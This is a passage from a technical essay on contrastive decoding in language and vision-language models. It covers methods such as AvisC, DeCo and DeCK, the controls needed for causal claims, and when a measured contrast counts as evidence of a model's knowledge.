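| Greedy decoding, from Bendre and colleagues | 76.7 | 5.7 | 85.5 |

Chen and colleagues call AvisC's pattern genuine suppression of hallucination, but they sampled at random, which adds errors of both kinds. The last row, calculated from Bendre and colleagues' counts for the same model and benchmark, is better than AvisC on both rates without contrast.

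The five-object test gives better evidence that a contrast can contain information about the picture. AvisC's contrast favoured the true object in nearly every question, and this measurement involves no sampling, plausibility constraint or "Yes" answers. Chen and colleagues also rotated the order of the answers, so a preference for one letter can't explain this result.

Their accuracy figures need more caution. AvisC raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.1% at a strength of 1 and to 87.2% at 3, while the noised image lowered it to 69.2% and 63.3%. All these figures are from sampling at temperature 1, with no greedy baseline. Suppose the true object leads its only rival by a margin of 0.9, and the reference pass scores the two equally. The contrast is then also 0.9, so adding it doubles the margin. Sampling now picks the true object 86% of the time instead of 71%, but greedy decoding would have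 picked it anyway. A contrast can therefore favor the right object in nearly every question without correcting any of the main pass's greedy answers.

SID's results show why it matters to count new errors as well as corrections. SID corrected 288 wrong answers and spoiled 81 correct ones, while AvisC corrected 255 and spoiled 15. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength to 3, SID's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.2%, while accuracy with the misleading instruction, which had spoiled only 8 answers, rose from 77.5% to 83.2%.

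AvisC's advantage disappeared when the model wrote whole descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark for image descriptions, 48.0% of the descriptions written with AvisC contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling. The text already written may be part of the reason. When Chen and colleagues gave the ordinary decoder an opening written with AvisC, the hallucination rate in the rest of the description rose from 21.3% to 23.3%. Openings written with the three other contrasts also raised the rate, but only by about 1.2 points.

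Another experiment added descriptive words such as "bright" and "colorful" to an opening without naming any new objects. The share of continuations with a hallucinated object rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. But the model also mentioned more objects, 195 instead of 135, and the share of mentions that were wrong hardly changed. A score for a whole caption therefore mixes the effect of the contrast on each object with its effects on style and on how many objects the model names.

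### Controls for a causal claim

The two passes are enough to show that a photograph affected an answer. Most of the controls above test the stronger claims that the contrast improves answers and that it does so because of what is in the photograph. The table matches each control to the explanation it can rule out.

| Other explanation for a better score | Control | Result that would rule it out |
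|---|---|---|
| Sampling makes avoidable errors | Greedy decoding with and without the contrast | The contrast improves on greedy decoding |
| The plausibility constraint removes bad answers | The same constraint without a contrast | The contrast adds to the gain |
| The method favours one answer everywhere | The contrast's average, or the best constant, for every question | The actual contrast does better than both |
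| Any disturbance of that size would help | Random numbers, or the contrast from another question | The matching contrast does better |
| The test rewards reversing the training prior | Answers drawn without the picture, and held-out questions with ordinary frequencies | The method beats the random answers and keeps its ordinary accuracy |
| The contrast changed the earlier text | The same text for every method, with scores read at one position | The true answer still gains on its rivals |

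An oracle is useful when a control finds no difference, because it shows how large an effect the test could have missed.

Replacing the contrast with one from another question is a stricter control than replacing it with random numbers, because it keeps the real distribution of values, including any general preference for "Yes", and breaks only the link to the picture. This is harder to do for captions, where the researcher would also have to match the position and the candidate words.

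A regression can combine several of these controls on yes-or-no questions. Let $m$ be the margin of "Yes" in the main pass and $r$ the margin in the reference pass. On one set of questions, the researcher fits

$$\log\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}=a+b\,m+c\,(m-r)$$

and then tests the prediction on another set. The constant $a$ absorbs a general preference for one answer, and $b$ allows for a main pass that is too confident or not confident enough. Contrastive decoding fixes these values at $a=0$, $b=1$ and $c=\alpha$. If the prediction on new questions is no better with $c$ than without it, the contrast adds no usable information in this form to what the main pass already provides. If $c$ is reliably negative, the contrast is informative, but the decoder should subtract it instead of adding it.

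## When a measured effect is evidence of knowledge

A contrast that passes these controls adds something useful to the main pass. Whether it adds knowledge depends on what differs between the passes.

### The opposite roles of stored facts

In the additive model, the margin of one answer over another is $s + e$, where $s$ here comes from facts stored in the weights and $e$ comes from evidence in the prompt. When the reference pass leaves out a passage, the stored facts cancel, which is the purpose of the method. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) use a similar contrast in *CoRect* because they see parametric knowledge as the source of the error. In their example, a model says from memory that a housing scheme began in 1979, although the passage in the prompt gives 1980.

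When a smaller model supplies the reference pass, both models read the same prompt. With $L$ for the larger model and $S$ for the smaller one, the contrast is

$$(s_L-s_S)+(e_L-e_S)$$

If the two models use the prompt equally well, subtracting the smaller model's output from the larger model's should leave only parametric knowledge, the stored facts that the larger model has and the smaller one lacks. Chuang and colleagues hope for the same result when they subtract the output of an earlier layer.

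For a photograph, the target is the model's use of evidence in the image, because no model has stored the colour of the banana in a new picture. The model needs stored knowledge to recognise a banana, but the method tries to remove the stored association between bananas and yellow.

A large contrast can therefore be a sign of ignorance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model favours the right answer about a famous city by 8.0 with a passage and 7.5 without it, a contrast of 0.5. For an obscure village, the margins are 5.0 and −1.0, a contrast of 6.0. The model needed the passage to answer correctly about the village, yet treating the contrast as a measure of stored knowledge would imply that it knows more about the village than about the city.

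### What "the model knows" can mean

| Meaning of "the model knows" | What a contrast could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| It answers correctly in different wordings | Whether adding the contrast ranks right answers higher | Where the information comes from |
| A probe can decode the information from its activations | That a change in the input reaches the output | That the information is absent, since it may cancel when both passes contain it |
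| It uses the information to answer | The effect of the information, if nothing else differs between the passes | Which internal state carries the effect |
| It meets philosophical conditions on belief and knowledge | Whether the answer depends on the relevant part of the question | Truth, justification or agreement with the model's other answers |

The simplest behavioural definition, in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), credits a model with a fact if it correctly fills in the missing word in a sentence. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, treat knowledge as a matter of degree. For a question $q$, they pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $b$ and count how often a score $S$ ranks the correct one higher:

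$$K_q=\text{share of pairs }(a,b)\text{ with }S(q,a)>S(q,b)$$

The average over paraphrases of the question is the model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that score. The paper's experiment used one wording per question to save computation. The score can be a probability or the output of a probe. It could also be the result of contrastive decoding, so one test would be to calculate $K_q$ from the main pass alone, then again after adding the contrast. In the "obvious blindness" example, the contrast puts "Invertebrates" above the correct "Bees", so $K_q$ would fall.

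Decoding a fact from activations is harder to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own probes may similarly track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

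Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require a belief-like representation to be accurate and coherent, to work the same way across topics, and to be used by the model. To test for use, a researcher could alter the internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it looks false, then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This test is also a contrast, but it changes an internal state. A contrast between two prompts shows that the model uses the prompt, but doesn't show that it uses a particular internal representation.

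Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) uses several definitions to assess whether Llama-3-8B knows that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed that they are, but it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. Under a strict definition, which requires a belief to fit with everything else the model believes, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. Under a pragmatic definition it does, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is usually a good guide. It also counts as having a justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals.

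Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups accepted that language models could know things in theory.

One definition of knowledge popular with both groups requires that the answer come from an intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth, and not from luck. Comparing a model's answers with and without part of the question can help identify lucky ones. Fierro and colleagues mention a study that discarded facts a model could still predict when crucial parts of the question were missing, since the model might be guessing. If a question about a singer's spouse gets the same answer without the singer's name, the answer doesn't show knowledge of that singer.

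Testing a model's coherence requires many questions. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked whether models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability. Under this law, an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely that circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models, and persistent incoherence was a sign that the judgment was wrong. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence, but modest adjustments were usually enough to restore it. It also distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability among the model's other beliefs, and a single margin can measure only strength.

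*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats each output as a noisy measurement of a model's beliefs. On this view, one contrast from one prompt is just one such measurement. The paper also found that models' stated probabilities measure their beliefs relatively well, especially in highly capable models. For those models, asking directly may be a better test of belief than contrasting two passes.

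### Right answers that fade before the last layer

In *MLLM Can See?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which a model loses track of what is in a picture. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and collected the objects it mentioned that weren't there. For each one, they gave the model the preceding text again and read the next-token probabilities after every layer. When a correct token was among the plausible candidates, it was often more probable than the hallucinated one in layers 20 to 28 of 32, but less probable after that.

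They suspect that the language prior suppresses what the model has seen. When they removed the picture, 91% of the hallucinated tokens were still among the plausible candidates. That figure needs to be compared with the figure for correct tokens, many of which may also be plausible without the picture, especially after several sentences of description.

Their method, DeCo, adds the logits of an earlier layer, $z_A$, to those of the last layer, $z_N$. The multiplier $c$ is larger when the earlier layer is more confident. The sum can be rewritten as

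$$z_N+c\,z_A=(1+c)\left[z_N-\frac{c}{1+c}\,(z_N-z_A)\right]$$

Apart from the overall scale, DeCo is contrastive decoding with a negative strength. Suppose "tree" leads "car" by 2.0 at the earlier layer but trails by 0.3 at the final layer. DoLa ranks tokens by the change between layers, which is −2.3 for this margin, so with the same earlier layer it would favour "car". DeCo with $c=0.3$ gives $-0.3+0.3\times2.0=+0.3$, so it chooses "tree".

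| Captions with an absent object (%), greedy decoding | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 58.8 | 31.8 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Earlier layer subtracted (DoLa) | 48.4 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| Earlier layer added (DeCo) | 41.2 | 27.0 | 37.8 | 42.2 |

DeCo did better than ordinary decoding in all four models, while DoLa did slightly worse in three. GPT-4o rated LLaVA's captions about equally detailed with and without DeCo, so LLaVA probably didn't improve just by mentioning less. These models are old, but the result undermines any general rule that later layers add the knowledge.

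The same fading happens with text. Ma and colleagues examined 500 questions where the passage contradicted the model's memory. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction, and in 128 of these it lost its lead only at the end. With Llama2-7B, Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.3% to 70.8% by reading the answer from the best earlier layer.

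Briefly ranking the correct answer first is still weak evidence that the model knows it. The answer appears in the passage, so it may rank first because it is prominent. Ma and colleagues accept that some changes in rank may be part of normal reasoning. A useful control would be to count how often wrong words from the same passage also briefly rank first.

### An answer that a probe finds and the model does not give

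In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe was at least 96.9% accurate at recovering the answer that the premises supported, but the models' "Yes" or "No" was right only 35% to 53% of the time. Applying the vocabulary head to the layer that the probe read gave the right answer 50% to 58% of the time, so that layer contained the information in a form that the head could not yet turn into an answer.

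Ding and Zhang then tested whether the model uses this information. Erasing one direction from the vectors of Qwen2.5-7B removed 96% of the difference between its outputs for paired questions with opposite answers, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But they ran this test only on questions that agree with common sense. On questions where the probe and the answer disagree, moving the vector along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

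Replacing the whole vector with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because the replacement happened at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the vector is already close to the output. The experiment may largely have copied the other question's answer.

The format of the question mattered more than any of these interventions. Qwen2.5-7B was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B. So the model could express the information, just not as "Yes" or "No". This comparison is more reliable evidence than the probe, because the probe's labels partly coincided with the form of the question. A probe fitted to one template averaged only 67% on the others.

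In contrastive decoding, a contrast near zero between "Yes" and "No" doesn't prove that the model ignored the premises, because they may affect the margin between two arrows. The encoded answer also isn't a true belief about the world, since it contradicts the fact that smoking causes lung cancer.

Gekhman and colleagues found a more persistent gap in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but when the researchers supplied it, a probe ranked it above every wrong one. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than any score based on output probabilities. This difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so its size depends on the model.

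### Answers that a strict test rejects

A model sometimes appears ignorant because its correct answer is marked wrong. For example, it may call the owner of a Paris metro station "RATP Group" where the answer key has the company's full French name. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by restricting the decoder to a list with one name per entity. With this restriction, Llama-3.1-70B's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, rose from 32.3% to 46.0%.

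The list also limits the model to answers of the right type, so a question about a language gets a list of languages. With one list of 3.6 million entities for all questions, the score was 35.8%. Unique names therefore account for 3.5 points of the gain, and the narrower lists for the other 10.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the split was 8.3 and 3.9. In one case, the model named Punjabi as the language of a television series when it answered freely, but chose Hindi, the correct answer, when it had the list. Punjabi and Hindi are different languages, so the change was not just a matter of naming. The model could choose the right answer from a list but did not recall it unaided.

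Alternative names can also distort a contrast. Suppose a model gives "NYC" 60% and "New York City" 20% without a passage, and 20% and 60% with it. The contrast for "New York City" is $\log 3\approx1.1$, although the two names together have 80% in both cases. A contrast meant to measure knowledge should use each answer's total probability across all its names.

### New facts and stubborn old ones

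Knowledge editing tries to change what a model treats as true. The simplest way is to state the new fact in the prompt, for example "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma". Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call a fact stubborn if the model still gives its old answer. They recorded the logits of the old and new answers with and without such a statement. The margins below are calculated from their figures for Llama-2-7B.

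| New answer over old answer | Without the statement | With the statement | Effect of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bulgaria" over "United States" | −11.1 | +6.3 | +17.3 |
| "English" over "French" | −7.1 | −0.5 | +6.5 |
| "Australia" over "Europe" | −13.7 | −4.6 | +9.0 |

The last two edits failed for different reasons. The statement that London is in Australia had a larger effect than the statement that France's official language is English, but the model's initial preference for the old answer was also stronger in the London case. The contrast separates the effect of the new statement from that initial preference, and the two can't be distinguished from the final answer alone.

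Their method, DeCK, subtracts 0.2 times the log-probabilities of the pass without the statement, which corresponds to a strength of 0.25. For "English" this gives a margin of $-0.5+0.2\times7.1=+0.9$, so the edit succeeds. For "Australia" the margin is still −1.9. The plausibility constraint would exclude "Australia" anyway, because it trails by 4.64 and even the lenient threshold of 0.01 allows only 4.61. To keep such tokens eligible, DeCK first raises the scores of words related to the new fact.

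On questions that require several connected facts, DeCK raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 85.4% to 91.3%. Accuracy reached 89.1% without the boost for related words, so most of the gain comes from the subtraction. On facts where editing had failed for more than two thirds of the questions tried, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 55.9%. At a contrast strength of 1, the overall score fell to 80.2%, below the score with no contrast.

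These edits are deliberately false, and DeCK succeeds when the model's answer matches them. The best evidence of what Llama-2-7B knows about France is its lead of 7.1 for "French" when the prompt contains no statement. That lead is in the reference pass, which DeCK subtracts.

### From an effect to a claim about knowledge

An effect is evidence of knowledge only if it is more common when the model knows the answer than when it doesn't. In odds, Bayes' rule is

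$$\frac{P(\text{knows}\mid\text{effect})}{P(\text{doesn't}\mid\text{effect})}=\frac{P(\text{knows})}{P(\text{doesn't})}\times\frac{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{knows})}{P(\text{effect}\mid\text{doesn't})}$$

Suppose the model knows half the answers, and the contrast favours its chosen answer in 95% of the cases where it knows and 90% of those where it doesn't. Observing the effect raises the probability that the model knows the answer from 50% to 51%. If the rate when it doesn't know were 20%, the probability would rise to 83%. To estimate these rates, researchers need a test of knowledge that doesn't rely on the contrast.

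For a single answer A, the full conclusion would be that the model knows A and that the contrast results from this knowledge. The argument needs these premises:

| Premise | Test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The treatment raises A's margin over plausible rivals | Two passes, with the alternative names of each answer added up |
| The relevant information causes the rise, not a change in length, format or image quality | Several realistic replacements that leave everything else the same |
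| The effect follows the fact and not the wording | Paraphrases, negations and other answer formats |
| The information comes from the claimed source | For stored facts, no evidence in the prompt and a changed subject; for a passage or picture, changed evidence |
| An internal state encodes the information | A probe tested on new topics and new wordings |
| The model uses that state to answer | Erasing or replacing the state, with a check for self-repair in later layers |
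| A is true and fits the model's other answers | An independent source, and questions about what follows from A |

Some claims need only some of these premises. A researcher can show that a model answers correctly across different wordings by asking it and checking the answers, without a probe or a contrast. A claim that the model followed a passage doesn't require the passage to be true. The finetuned models that repeated implanted falsehoods would meet most of the other premises but fail the one about truth.

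The contrast is most useful when the treatment matches the claim. The "French" example asks for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. To test whether the model knows the answer, a researcher could replace Champagnat with somebody from Japan and measure how much the lead "French" has over "Japanese" falls. A large fall across several wordings of the question would show that the answer depends on who the question is about. To check that the model has both facts, the researcher could then ask separately for Champagnat's nationality and the official language of France.
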